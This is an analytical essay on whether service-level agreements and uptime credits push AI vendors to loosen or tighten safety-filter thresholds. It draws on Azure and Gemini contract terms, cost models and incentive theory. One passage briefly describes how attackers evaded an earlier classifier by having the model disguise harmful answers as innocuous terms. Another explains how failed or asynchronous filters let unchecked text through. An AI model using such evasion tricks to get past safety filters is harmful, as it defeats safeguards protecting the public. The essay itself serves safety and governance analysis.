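# How service-level contracts and uptime commitments shape the strictness of AI safety filtering

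## What a safety filter decides and what a service-level agreement promises

Companies that sell access to large AI models usually run a second, smaller model, called a safety filter, beside the main one. The filter reads users' requests or the main model's answers and can block, flag or reroute whatever looks dangerous. The vendor, the company that supplies the model or the filter, often decides how readily the filter acts. Sometimes the deployer, the business that builds a product on the model and serves end users, can also adjust this setting.

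Vendors also sign contracts, many of which contain a service-level agreement (SLA). An SLA promises a measured level of service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and states the remedy if the vendor falls short. Safety filters affect the service customers receive because every filter stops some harmless requests along with the harmful ones. A customer whose harmless request is stopped has paid for an answer and not received it. Whether contracts make filters laxer, stricter or neither is an open question. It is fairly easy to tell what a contract rewards, but much harder to find proof that a contract changed a particular filter.

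### Where the filter sits

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, filters content in a fairly typical way. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Customers can configure the policies. If the prompt reaches the blocked severity, the call fails with error code 400. If the prompt passes but the answer does not, the customer can get a reply with the ordinary success code, 200, and a marker saying that the content filter ended the text. If the application streams the answer, showing words as the model writes them, the text breaks off partway. A program that only counts response codes will log the first kind of block as an error and the second as a success, which matters when a contract relies on those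 counts.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says on its help pages that its classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and that it sends many flagged requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them. For biology questions the fallback was Opus 5, which is less skilled in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user still gets an answer, though a weaker one, so a mistaken flag does less damage than a mistaken refusal would.

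A filter can also use more than one classifier. Anthropic's earlier design judged questions and answers separately, and attackers got around it by having the model disguise its answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage replacement that reads the answer together with the question. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that takes more. The first stage can flag exchanges more readily because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

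### Moving the threshold

Most such filters produce a score first and a verdict second. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, an open-source filtering platform, give the arithmetic in full. Their filter is a language model whose first output word is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, it assigns each word a raw number, z, and these convert into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

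The filter then acts if p(unsafe) is at least the threshold τ, a number between 0 and 1 that the administrator sets. Wang and Li's presets range from 0.3, at which the filter acts on borderline cases, to 0.7, at which it acts only when the model is fairly confident. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter, so it produces fewer false negatives (harmful requests that get through) and more false positives (harmless requests that the filter stops). For a given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error risks increasing the other.

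*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports the trade-off between catching harmful requests and flagging safe ones for a classifier built at the company Reflection to review logged conversations. The test set held 1,716 safe requests and 1,479 harmful ones. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. Raising that limit to 10% increased the share caught to 88.6%, which means 148 more harmful requests caught and about 86 more safe ones flagged.

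The move from 5% to 10% looks much worse in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, it would catch 100 more harmful requests per million and flag about 50,000 more harmless ones. A team reviewing logs might accept that, since a false flag takes a reviewer some minutes, but it would be unacceptable for a filter that blocks paying customers in real time. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared designs for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, one-fiftieth of the 5% budget. They also report that an earlier version's 0.38% refusal rate, together with 23% extra computation, "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

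Some filters can't be adjusted gradually. Ovalle and colleagues also tested general-purpose reasoning models instructed to act as filters, and found that their scores cluster near 0 and 1. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit but only 46.6% at the 5% limit. Qwen3Guard, a dedicated filter, has two settings, strict and loose, which differ in how they treat content the model labels controversial. The strict setting flagged 29.3% of safe requests and the loose one 5.9%. With filters like these, a little commercial pressure may have no effect on strictness, while slightly more may change it a great deal.

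The deployer may also have inherited the threshold and never looked at it, in which case a contract can hardly have influenced it. Developers commonly leave the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that two fine-tuned filters scored best at a threshold of around 0.1, on a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught.

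Retraining a filter or changing its design can reduce both errors at once. Anthropic's two-stage system wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use, compared with 0.38% for the first version. It also added only about 1% to computation, down from 23.7%, and attackers succeeded less often against it. Such improvements make a contract's influence harder to detect, because wrong refusals may fall either when a vendor loosens its filter under pressure or when it builds a better one.

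### What an SLA counts

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, defines three terms from that field. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed or the time a reply takes. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that quantity. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to hitting or missing the target. If missing the target has no explicit consequence, it is an SLO rather than an SLA.

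A service that promises 99.9% uptime can be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or 43.2 minutes, without breaking the promise (Google, *Availability Table*). Engineers call this allowance the error budget. They track how fast they are using it and use what is left to help decide whether to release new software, since every release risks breaking something.

A service-level agreement can also define availability by requests instead of minutes. Google runs its services from many places at once, so some part is nearly always up. Google's *Embracing Risk* therefore defines availability as the share of requests that succeed. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target can fail 250 of them and still meet the target.

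If the vendor misses the promised level, the usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on the bill. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* gives the example of an invented company that delivers messages by carrier pigeon. Its customers get 10% off for a month in which uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% off below 99%. They normally have to detect the breach, document it and claim the credit before a deadline. Microsoft warns that the definitions matter as much as the percentages. The pigeon company counts downtime only when all attempts to send a message fail, so a customer who loses one message in fifty, scattered through the month, gets no credit.

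### What each mistake costs the vendor

A simple model ties the two halves together. Suppose that each false positive costs the vendor an amount c, through complaints, refunds or lost custom, and that each false negative costs it m, through lawsuits, fines or scandal. The vendor then picks the threshold that makes the following sum as small as it can:

expected cost = (false positives × c) + (false negatives × m)

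Imagine a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The vendor can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Requests blocked in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Loose | 150 | 999 | 1,849 |

The strict filter setting stops 100 more harmful requests a day than the loose one, but it also wrongly blocks 8,991 more harmless ones. Strict is cheaper only if a miss, meaning a harmful request that gets through, costs the vendor more than about 90 times as much as a wrong block. If a wrong block costs $1 and a miss costs $100, the strict setting costs $14,990 a day and the loose one $15,999, so the vendor chooses strict. The vendor chooses loose if a miss costs $50, because strict then costs $12,490 a day and loose $8,499.

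The same reasoning gives a rule for single requests. If a request has probability p of being harmful, letting it through costs p × m on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c, so blocking costs less when p exceeds c / (c + m). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is a general treatment of decisions in which different errors carry different penalties. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, so a vendor that leaves its filter at that default is treating a miss and a wrong block as equally bad, provided the scores are accurate probabilities. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, gives a lending example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. The lender should then reject anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad risk. If a miss costs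 90 times as much as a wrong block, the threshold falls to about 1.1%.

Contracts affect the vendor's choice by changing c and m. A clause that requires the vendor to pay the customer for every blocked request raises c. An indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover the customer's legal costs and damages from a specified kind of claim, raises m if a missed request can cause that kind of claim. A liability cap, which limits what the customer can recover, lowers m. Even a small change in c or m can matter when the vendor is near the break-even point. In the $100 case above, a clause that doubled the cost of a wrong block to $2 would bring the totals to $24,980 for strict and $16,998 for loose, so the vendor would switch to loose.

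Under an SLA, however, failures within the error budget cost the vendor nothing, and then one more triggers a credit on the whole bill. The following figures apply the pigeon company's credit scale to the two settings, counting requests instead of minutes and assuming that nothing else goes wrong. If every blocked request counts as a failure, the strict setting gives 98.9% availability and a 25% credit, while the loose setting gives 99.8% and a 10% credit. If only wrongful blocks count, the strict setting gives just over 99.0% and a 10% credit, while the loose setting gives barely over 99.9% and no credit. Under the pigeon company's own definition, which requires everything to fail at once, the vendor would owe no credit at either setting. The pressure on the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on how the contract defines a failed request.

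The model has three weaknesses. First, it counts only costs that reach the vendor. A stranger poisoned with the help of a chatbot may never sue, and a researcher whose legitimate question the filter blocked may give up, so the model can leave out both losses. Second, it uses one average cost per miss, when most misses do no harm and a very few could be disastrous. Third, the break-even figure depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the strict setting would break even once a miss cost the vendor about nine times as much as a wrong block.

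The sum also leaves out the computation the filter needs, which affects how quickly a vendor can promise replies. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B at its high-effort setting wrote an average of 1,758 tokens (word fragments) per verdict and caught 66.1% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. At its low-effort setting, it wrote 146 tokens and caught 40.6%. A vendor that had promised quick replies would have a reason to prefer the low-effort setting. But the two runs used different software builds, and another model, Qwen3.8-27B, did slightly better with less effort, so a faster filter is not always worse.

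### Paying for what the customer can measure

The vendor can count exactly how many requests its filter blocks, but it learns that a harmful request got through only if somebody discovers it, because the log entry is the same as for a harmless one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of what happens when a contract pays for the visible part of a job and the other part matters too.

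Their opening example is teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, they may work harder, but critics expect them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods but of poorer quality, or wear out the machines. Incentive pay motivates effort and also directs it towards whatever the employer can measure.

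Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition is an extreme case of this. A homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure, but whose courtesy, care over details and good advice are not. They assume that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage without minding how the hours are divided. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, each hour spent on the unmeasured part costs the contractor some of it, so all the hours go to finishing on time and the job becomes worthless. The best contract of the kind they consider therefore has no bonus, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why completion bonuses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where the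 work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality.

In the less extreme version, whether a bonus for the measured task is worth paying depends on the sign of B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The best bonus is smaller, possibly below zero, when the tasks compete for the same attention (C₁₂ is positive), and larger when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

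If the customer is like the homeowner and the vendor like the contractor, the theory predicts that a contract measuring only uptime will lead the vendor to put effort into keeping the service up rather than making the filter accurate. The effect on the filter's threshold depends on whether a blocked request counts as downtime. If it does, the vendor has a reason to raise the threshold and let more through. If it doesn't, the contract gives the vendor no direct reason to move the threshold either way. The theory then predicts that the vendor would neglect the filter, retraining it late or leaving it at the default, which would make both kinds of error more common than they need to be.

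The comparison is imperfect because a contractor has only so many hours, whereas a company can hire a separate team for filters. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a similar division, in which an employer gives the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Still, the filter and the main model use the same processors, and the 23.7% of extra computation in Anthropic's first system suggests that they could compete for capacity. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose using rules in place of rewards, writing that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives." A customer that cannot measure a filter's accuracy can at least require the vendor to keep the filter switched on.

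Engineers' descriptions of their own work show some sign of the mechanism. According to Google's chapter on risk, a service failure can dissatisfy or harm users, lose their trust, reduce revenue, damage the brand and bring bad press. Some of these effects are very hard to measure, so Google's engineers focus on unplanned downtime to keep the problem manageable. This is the narrowing Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about. But the engineers did not necessarily ignore everything else, and the same chapter has an example in which Google would give up uptime to prevent a harm that uptime does not measure. If a fault in an address-book application began showing one user's private contacts to another, Google would think it right to take the whole service down while engineers fixed it.

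### Whether contract terms are big enough to matter

The address-book case fits a rival view that reputation and regulation determine how strict a filter is, and that the contract hardly matters. Google Search has no SLA with the public, yet an outage damages Google's reputation and reduces its advertising revenue. Service credits are also small. A 10% credit returns $1,000 to a customer paying $10,000 a month, but the vendor loses $120,000 a year if that customer leaves. According to Microsoft's guide, credits do not cover lost revenue, departing customers or reputational damage.

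Anthropic's account of Fable 5 also supports this view. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it said misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This fits the cost model with a very large m, and Anthropic did not mention a contract. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and, in its own tests, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It said it wanted to get the model's abilities to as many users as possible, so it evidently counted wrong blocks as a harm in themselves. However, a company's public explanation of a safety measure is weak evidence about its commercial motives, since it would have little reason to mention a customer's contract even if one had played a part.

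Concern for its reputation can make a vendor stricter if it fears a scandal over a harmful request the filter missed, or laxer if it fears becoming known for refusing ordinary questions. The rival view therefore doesn't give a general prediction about strictness unless we know which the vendor fears more. It also leaves out one way a small credit can have a large effect. Once a company adopts a number as its target, engineers watch it daily, and Google uses the gap between its error budget and actual failures to help decide when to release new software. If blocked requests count towards that number, the people who run the filter will hear about the blocks long before anyone claims a credit.

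Both views use the same equation but disagree about the size of its terms, so real cases can help to separate them. A vendor's reputation, and often its regulators, are the same for every customer, while contracts differ. If a vendor sets different thresholds for customers who signed different terms, reputation alone can't easily explain the difference. If every customer gets the same filter regardless of contract, the contracts probably had little effect on it. Different thresholds may also have another cause, because customers with different contracts often pose different risks. A hospital that has proved its identity poses less risk than an anonymous account, and a vendor might relax the filter for the hospital even if no clause required it.

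## How Google and Microsoft count a blocked request in their uptime guarantees

Google and Microsoft both promise that the AI models they sell will be available for a set share of each month. Both measure this mainly by HTTP status codes, the three-digit numbers that a web server sends with each reply. A code in the 200s means the request succeeded, one in the 400s means something was wrong with the request, and one in the 500s means the server failed. Both companies count codes in the 500s as failures. A request that a safety filter blocks normally gets a 200 or a 400, so wrongly blocking a request probably doesn't count against either company's uptime guarantee. Microsoft's wording and its rules on speed leave some doubt about this.

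### The two uptime promises

In its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026, Google Cloud promises 99.5% monthly uptime for its Gemini models, or 95% for models that it designates for shorter availability. A minute counts as downtime only if more than 5% of valid requests return a code in the 500s and this continues for at least five minutes in a row. Valid requests are those that follow Google's documentation and would normally get a reply without an error.

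These conditions exclude many failures. In a 30-day month, Google can be down for 216 minutes before it owes a credit, compared with 43.2 minutes under a 99.9% commitment. A four-minute outage never counts, however often it recurs, and neither does a 4% error rate that lasts all month. If uptime falls below 99.5%, the customer gets a credit of 10% of the month's bill for the service, rising to 25% below 99% and 50% below 95%.

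Microsoft (2025) makes its promise in the *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services*, dated 1 December 2025. The relevant terms are those for Azure AI Foundry Models, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. For each minute, Microsoft takes the share of requests that return an "Error Code", and it then averages these shares over every minute in the period:

uptime = 100% − average of the error rates for each minute

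A minute with no requests has an error rate of 0%. The customer gets a 10% credit if uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% if it falls below 99%. Microsoft has no equivalent of Google's 5% floor or five-minute rule, so scattered failures count. If one request in 500 fails, spread evenly over the month, uptime is 99.8% and Microsoft owes the customer a credit. The guarantee therefore covers more than "the service not answering at all", the one risk that the consultancy Redress Compliance tells customers it covers.

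### What a blocked request returns

Azure returns a 400 for a blocked prompt and a 200 for a blocked answer. If the application isn't streaming the answer, that 200 usually comes with no text. If the customer asked for several answers to one prompt, the filter can remove one and leave the rest, and Azure still returns a 200. Azure also returns a 200 when the filter is down and the answer goes out unchecked.

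The status code Gemini returns for a blocked request is harder to establish. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows sample replies for blocked prompts and blocked answers, but not their status codes. The reply to a blocked prompt has the usual format plus a field giving the reason for the block. If the filter stops an answer, Google removes the text and gives a reason for stopping, such as "SAFETY". A short guide from Google Cloud tells developers to detect blocks by checking these fields, which suggests that blocked requests don't come back as errors.

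Google does state the code for a related filter on the same platform, which checks images for child sexual abuse material before they reach Anthropic's Claude models. A request that this filter blocks returns a 200, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, blocked Gemini requests also return a 200. A forum reply doesn't bind Google, but together with the format of the sample responses it makes 200 very likely. A developer using Veo, Google's video model, asked in *Veo 3.1 Fast* which code a blocked request returns and whether Google bills for it, because the documentation didn't explain either.

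The status code also affects billing. Google charges only for requests that return a 200, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. A customer therefore seems to pay for the input of a blocked request, but not for a request that ends in a server error. In the forum thread *Receiving high volume of block_reason*, a customer who used Gemini to extract names and dates from documents complained that a rising number of requests were being blocked. Another worried about paying for blocked requests because they returned 200s.

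On these terms, Google earns a very small fee when it wrongly blocks a request and nothing when its server returns an error. One blocked request in that thread had 1,582 input tokens, which would cost about a tenth of a cent at Gemini 3.8 Flash's introductory price of $0.75 per million. A safety filter may not have caused the blocks in that thread, since Google gave the reason as "OTHER", a label for anything its named reasons don't cover.

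### Whether a 400 is an "Error Code"

Under Google's contract, only codes in the 500s count, so a 200 or a 400 does not. Microsoft's contract is less definite. It defines an Error Code as an "indication that an operation has failed" and introduces a code in the 500s with "such as".

A customer could argue that an example doesn't rule out other cases. A 400 also indicates that an operation has failed, and according to Microsoft's filter documentation, "the API call fails when the prompt triggers a content filter". On this reading, every blocked prompt counts as an error, so a stricter filter lowers the uptime figure.

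Other parts of the same contract favour the narrower reading. For real-time scoring in Azure Machine Learning, a service for running customers' own models, Microsoft counts a request as failed if it returns "an Error Code or an HTTP 4xx status code". The mention of 4xx codes would be redundant if "Error Code" already included them.

The terms for Purview, Microsoft's data-governance service, give little support to a customer who argues that Foundry counts codes in the 400s as errors. The Purview terms expressly exclude requests that return these codes and the Foundry terms do not, which could suggest that the codes count as errors unless they are excluded. But the exclusion can change the result even if a 400 is never an Error Code, because it removes the requests from the total as well as from the failures. Suppose that 1,000 requests include 100 with codes in the 400s and one with a code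 in the 500s. With the exclusion, one request in 900 has failed, so uptime is 99.89% and the customer earns a credit. Without it, one in 1,000 has failed, uptime is exactly 99.9%, and there is no credit.

Microsoft's measurements also fit the narrow reading. Its monitoring reference for Azure OpenAI counts only responses with status codes of 500 and above as failures when calculating availability, and it lists filter blocks under a separate metric called "Blocked Volume". The reference isn't part of the contract, but the contract directs customers to Azure's monitoring logs for the evidence they need to make a claim. Microsoft also decides the claims itself and promises only a "good faith determination". A court might interpret an unclear term against the company that drafted it, but few customers would sue over a service credit.

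A customer who won this argument would still have to get past the exclusions. Microsoft pays nothing for problems that result from a customer's failure to follow its acceptable-use policies. That would cover a prompt asking for help with a weapon, but not a harmless prompt blocked by mistake. Microsoft also excludes "faulty input", and its example is a request for a file that doesn't exist. A harmless prompt isn't faulty in that sense, though Microsoft advises developers to modify a blocked prompt and try again, which could suggest that the prompt was at fault.

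The exclusion for throttling, which means slowing down a customer's requests, is much broader. It covers Microsoft's throttling of "suspected abusive behavior", so Microsoft doesn't have to be right about the abuse. No similar exclusion covers prompts blocked only on suspicion. A customer whose prompts were wrongly blocked could therefore reasonably argue that none of the exclusions applies, but would need to show that the prompts were harmless, probably by reading them.

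### A $200,000 bill

Suppose a company pays Microsoft $200,000 a month for models that the guarantee covers, and sends requests at a steady rate. In one month, the filter wrongly blocks 2% of its prompts. Each block returns a 400, so on the narrow reading uptime is still 100% and the company gets nothing. In another month, server errors affect 0.2% of its requests, a tenth as many. Uptime is then 99.8%, and the company gets $20,000.

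The table compares the two contracts for the same bill, assuming that nothing else goes wrong in a 30-day month.

| Problem | Microsoft's credit | Google's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Filter wrongly blocks 2% of prompts all month | $0, or $50,000 if a 400 is an Error Code | $0 |
| Server errors on 0.2% of requests all month | $20,000 | $0 |
| Server errors on 4% of requests all month | $50,000 | $0 |
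| Server errors on every request for four hours | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Microsoft's figures depend on requests arriving evenly, because its formula gives every minute the same weight. If all the company's traffic came during eight hours of the day, the other sixteen would count as error-free. A 0.2% error rate during those eight hours would then average out at 0.067%, uptime would be 99.93%, and the company would not receive the $20,000. Quiet minutes can also help the customer. If a program sends a single request in a minute and it fails, the error rate for that minute is 100%. Forty-four such minutes in a month are enough to earn a credit, even if those requests are a tiny fraction of the company's traffic.

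The $20,000 is also uncertain because Microsoft limits credits to the fees for the affected resource, so a company that spreads its spending over several resources would get less. Microsoft adds that credits apply "only with respect to the actual downtime". Read very strictly, this could mean 10% of the fees for the part of the service that failed. That part is worth $400 here, so the credit would be $40. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the contract, which defines a credit as a percentage of the total fees paid for the service in the period, but Microsoft could still argue for it.

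The dispute over "such as" could in principle affect the filter's threshold. Microsoft's credit scale for Foundry is the same as the pigeon company's, so if every block were an Error Code and no exclusion applied, the strict and loose settings from the previous section would again lead to credits of 25% and 10%. On this customer's bill, those credits would be $50,000 and $20,000 a month. Microsoft would therefore save $30,000 a month by loosening the filter, though it would save nothing under the narrow reading.

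A stricter filter can even raise measured uptime slightly. Suppose the model fails on 0.102% of the requests that reach it, which puts uptime just below 99.9% and earns the company a $20,000 credit. If the filter first blocks 2% of prompts, those prompts still count in the total but never reach the model, so they can't cause a server error. The error rate falls to 0.09996%, uptime rises just above 99.9%, and the company loses its credit. This effect works against the customer, but it is far too small to motivate anyone.

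One good reason to leave blocks out of an uptime guarantee is that customers choose some of the thresholds themselves. Azure's filter policies are configurable, and Google's configurable filters, which are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, offer several levels of strictness. A vendor that paid credits for blocks would be paying some customers for the consequences of their own settings. Google also doesn't update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, so it couldn't adjust that filter for existing users after a month with many blocks. This reason is weaker for filters that customers can't turn off, because only the vendor can correct a mistake in them.

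### How the speed guarantees treat blocked answers

Both companies also guarantee speed, measured in tokens per second, but only to customers who reserve capacity in advance (called provisioned throughput). They differ in how they treat an answer that the filter cut short.

Google divides the month into five-minute intervals and takes the median speed in each. The target is 60 tokens per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 110 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the only three models covered. Google must beat the target in 99% of intervals or give a credit of 10% to 50%. It counts only streamed answers that return a 200 status code and run to more than 75 tokens. This excludes blocked prompts, which produce no answer, and answers that the filter stops within the first 75 tokens. An answer that the filter stops later can still count, but at the speed the model had reached, so the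 block itself doesn't lower the measured speed.

If an answer takes less than a second and has no more tokens than the target number for one second, Microsoft records it as having exactly met the target. It records an answer of one token or none as having a speed of zero. It then takes the average speed, rather than the median, of all successful requests in each minute. If the average falls below the target in more than 1% of the month's minutes, the customer gets a 10% credit.

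A blocked prompt returns a 400, so it presumably doesn't count as a successful request or enter the average. A blocked answer returns a 200, often with no text, so it might enter the average as a zero. If the target is 25 tokens per second and the model normally writes 30, emptying one of five answers in a minute would lower the average to 24, and Microsoft would miss the target for that minute. In a busier minute, the filter would have to empty more than one answer in six for Microsoft to miss the target. The customer would need more than 432 such minutes in a 30-day month to get a credit.

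This is the only place in the two contracts where a filter's decision, rather than its malfunction, might cost the vendor money, though even this is doubtful. The rule refers to tokens that a call generates, and the model may have generated a full answer before the filter removed it. An empty answer returned within a second would also count as on target under the rule for short answers. The zero looks more like an accident of drafting than an attempt to discourage filtering. If it has any effect, it gives Microsoft a slight reason to loosen the filter on answers, but not the filter on prompts.

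The speed guarantees also do little to discourage slow filters. Google starts timing at the first token it returns, and Microsoft counts only the tokens after the first. A filter that took three seconds to check the prompt would annoy users without affecting either measurement. Only a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it could reduce the measured speed, which would give the vendor some reason to prefer a lighter check.

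### Whether the credits are large enough to matter

Both contracts support the earlier objection that service credits are too small to matter. Google caps its credits at half of the month's bill for the service. Microsoft caps them at the full month's fees, but its largest uptime credit for Foundry is 25%. Both companies make the credit the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy". With the bill in the table, a business that lost $1 million in sales during a four-hour outage would get a $20,000 credit. It would also have to claim the credit within 30 days for Google or 60 days for Microsoft, and supply details of the failure.

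The guarantees also allow a lot of downtime. A faulty change to Google's safety-filtering service raised Gemini's error rates for 118 minutes on 27 February 2026, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). Even if all of those minutes had counted as downtime, uptime for the month would have been about 99.7%, still above the level Google promises.

The objection is weaker for large outages, because they can hit many customers at once. If 1,000 customers with $200,000 bills went through the same four-hour failure and all of them claimed, the vendor would owe $20 million. The credit for a wrongly blocked request is almost certainly zero, so doubling the credit scale would give vendors more reason to prevent server errors but no more reason to make their filters accurate. If the same engineers did both jobs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that larger credits would draw effort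 away from the filter.

Engineers who watch an uptime target every day wouldn't notice the blocks either, if their figure resembles the availability metric that Microsoft gives its customers. That metric would stay the same even if a filter suddenly began blocking twice as many prompts. The increase would appear under Blocked Volume, which doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. OpenAI's public figures are even less useful for spotting a problem with a filter. In *Users may experience elevated error rate for gpt-4o-mini in the API*, OpenAI says that it reports availability in aggregate across all tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers may experience different availability.

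The sole-remedy clauses may matter more than the credits because they take away claims a customer might otherwise have. Google's clause applies to failures to meet the promised uptime or speed. A wrong block isn't such a failure, so the clause doesn't prevent a customer from seeking other compensation, though the main agreement may. Microsoft's clause is broader and covers "any performance or availability issues". If a wrong block counts as a performance issue, the customer's only remedy is a service credit, and on the narrow reading of Error Code, a wrong block doesn't earn one.

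In the cost model, this lowers c, the vendor's cost for each wrong block. A lower c favours a stricter filter, the opposite of what one would expect from a contract that rewards uptime. We can't tell from the contract how much stricter, and neither company's documentation links a threshold to these terms. The clause doesn't protect Microsoft from losing customers who get tired of wrong blocks.

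## What happens when the filter itself breaks down

Like other software, a safety filter sometimes crashes or runs too slowly to keep up with traffic, so its designers have to decide in advance what happens when it does. A filter that fails open lets requests and answers pass unchecked until it recovers, while one that fails closed blocks them. An uptime guarantee gives the vendor a reason to fail open, because a server error usually counts against the guarantee and an unchecked answer doesn't.

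### Azure's rule

Azure OpenAI fails open. If the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still returns a 200 status, according to Microsoft. The only sign is an error note inside the reply with the message "The contents are not filtered", and the rest of Microsoft's sample reply looks like any other success. Microsoft advises developers to check for the note. The rule has been in place since at least 2024, when Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation stated it in almost the same words.

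An application that ignores the note will show its user the unchecked answer. The deployer can instead have the application look for the note and discard the answer, which turns Azure's fail-open rule into a fail-closed one for that application's users. Azure still records a success, but the user receives nothing, so the downtime counts against any uptime promise the deployer made to its own customers rather than against Microsoft's.

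A filter that fails to finish in time may matter as much as one that breaks down completely. A filter that slows down under heavy load misses more deadlines, and each missed deadline can let an unchecked answer through. Filtering then becomes laxer even though no one has changed the threshold. Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the time limit or the number of answers that go out this way, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

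### Two parts at 99.9%

Suppose that the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the filter fails closed, the customer gets an answer only when both are working:

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

Suppose a model and its safety filter are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If every request needs both, the combined service is up about 99.8% of the time, which breaks a 99.9% promise. In a 30-day month, that means about 86 minutes of downtime instead of the 43 the promise allows. With separate filters for prompts and answers, each at 99.9%, uptime would fall to about 99.7%.

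If the filter fails open, the service's uptime stays at 99.9%, but about 1 in 1,000 requests goes unchecked. The table applies Microsoft's credit scale to the $200,000 monthly bill from the previous section, assuming that requests and failures are spread evenly over the month.

| When the filter is down | Requests answered, per million | Answers sent unchecked | Credit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed, with a code in the 500s | 998,001 | 0 | $20,000 |
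| Fail closed, with a code in the 400s | 998,001 | 0 | $0 on the narrow reading |
| Fail open | 999,000 | 999 | $0 |

The middle row counts against the idea that an uptime contract forces a vendor to fail open. The vendor could refuse the unchecked requests with an error code in the 400s. Customers would get the same poor service as in the first row, but the vendor would probably owe them no credit.

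A vendor that wanted to fail closed and still deliver 99.9% uptime would need about 99.95% each from the model and the filter. It could instead run two copies of the filter, either of which can do the work. If each copy is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only one-millionth of the time. Either option costs money, whereas failing open costs almost nothing at the time.

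Failing open can also be cheaper under the first section's cost model, even for a vendor that prefers a strict filter. If one request in a thousand is harmful, failing open for 1,000 requests lets through one harmful request on average, which the strict setting would have caught 95% of the time. Failing closed blocks about 990 harmless requests that the strict setting would have let through. Failing closed is therefore cheaper only if a miss costs the vendor roughly 1,000 times as much as a wrong block. The strict setting was worth choosing at a ratio of about 90, so a vendor with a ratio of 200 would run a strict filter and let it fail open.

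This arithmetic holds only if the failures are independent. If one power cut takes down both the model and the filter, failing closed loses no extra requests and failing open lets none through unfiltered, because the model can't answer any.

### Sending the text before the check finishes

Azure also lets customers receive text before the filter has checked it, even when the filter is working normally. By default, Azure checks each chunk of the answer before releasing it. With the asynchronous filter, Azure sends each word as soon as the model writes it and checks the text in parallel. This removes all the delay from filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, but the user may see harmful text before the filter catches it. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream then stops.

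A model that writes 50 tokens a second, at roughly four characters each, takes about five seconds to produce a thousand characters, or about 170 English words. In Microsoft's sample, which requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the application receives the opening of the song before it receives a message that the filter has found protected text.

Microsoft recommends that applications using the asynchronous mode delete or obscure text once the warning arrives. Doing so works fairly well for an insult on a screen, but it does little about dangerous instructions that the user has already copied, and nothing if the user is running their own program and keeps the text. Microsoft suggests the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative-writing assistants.

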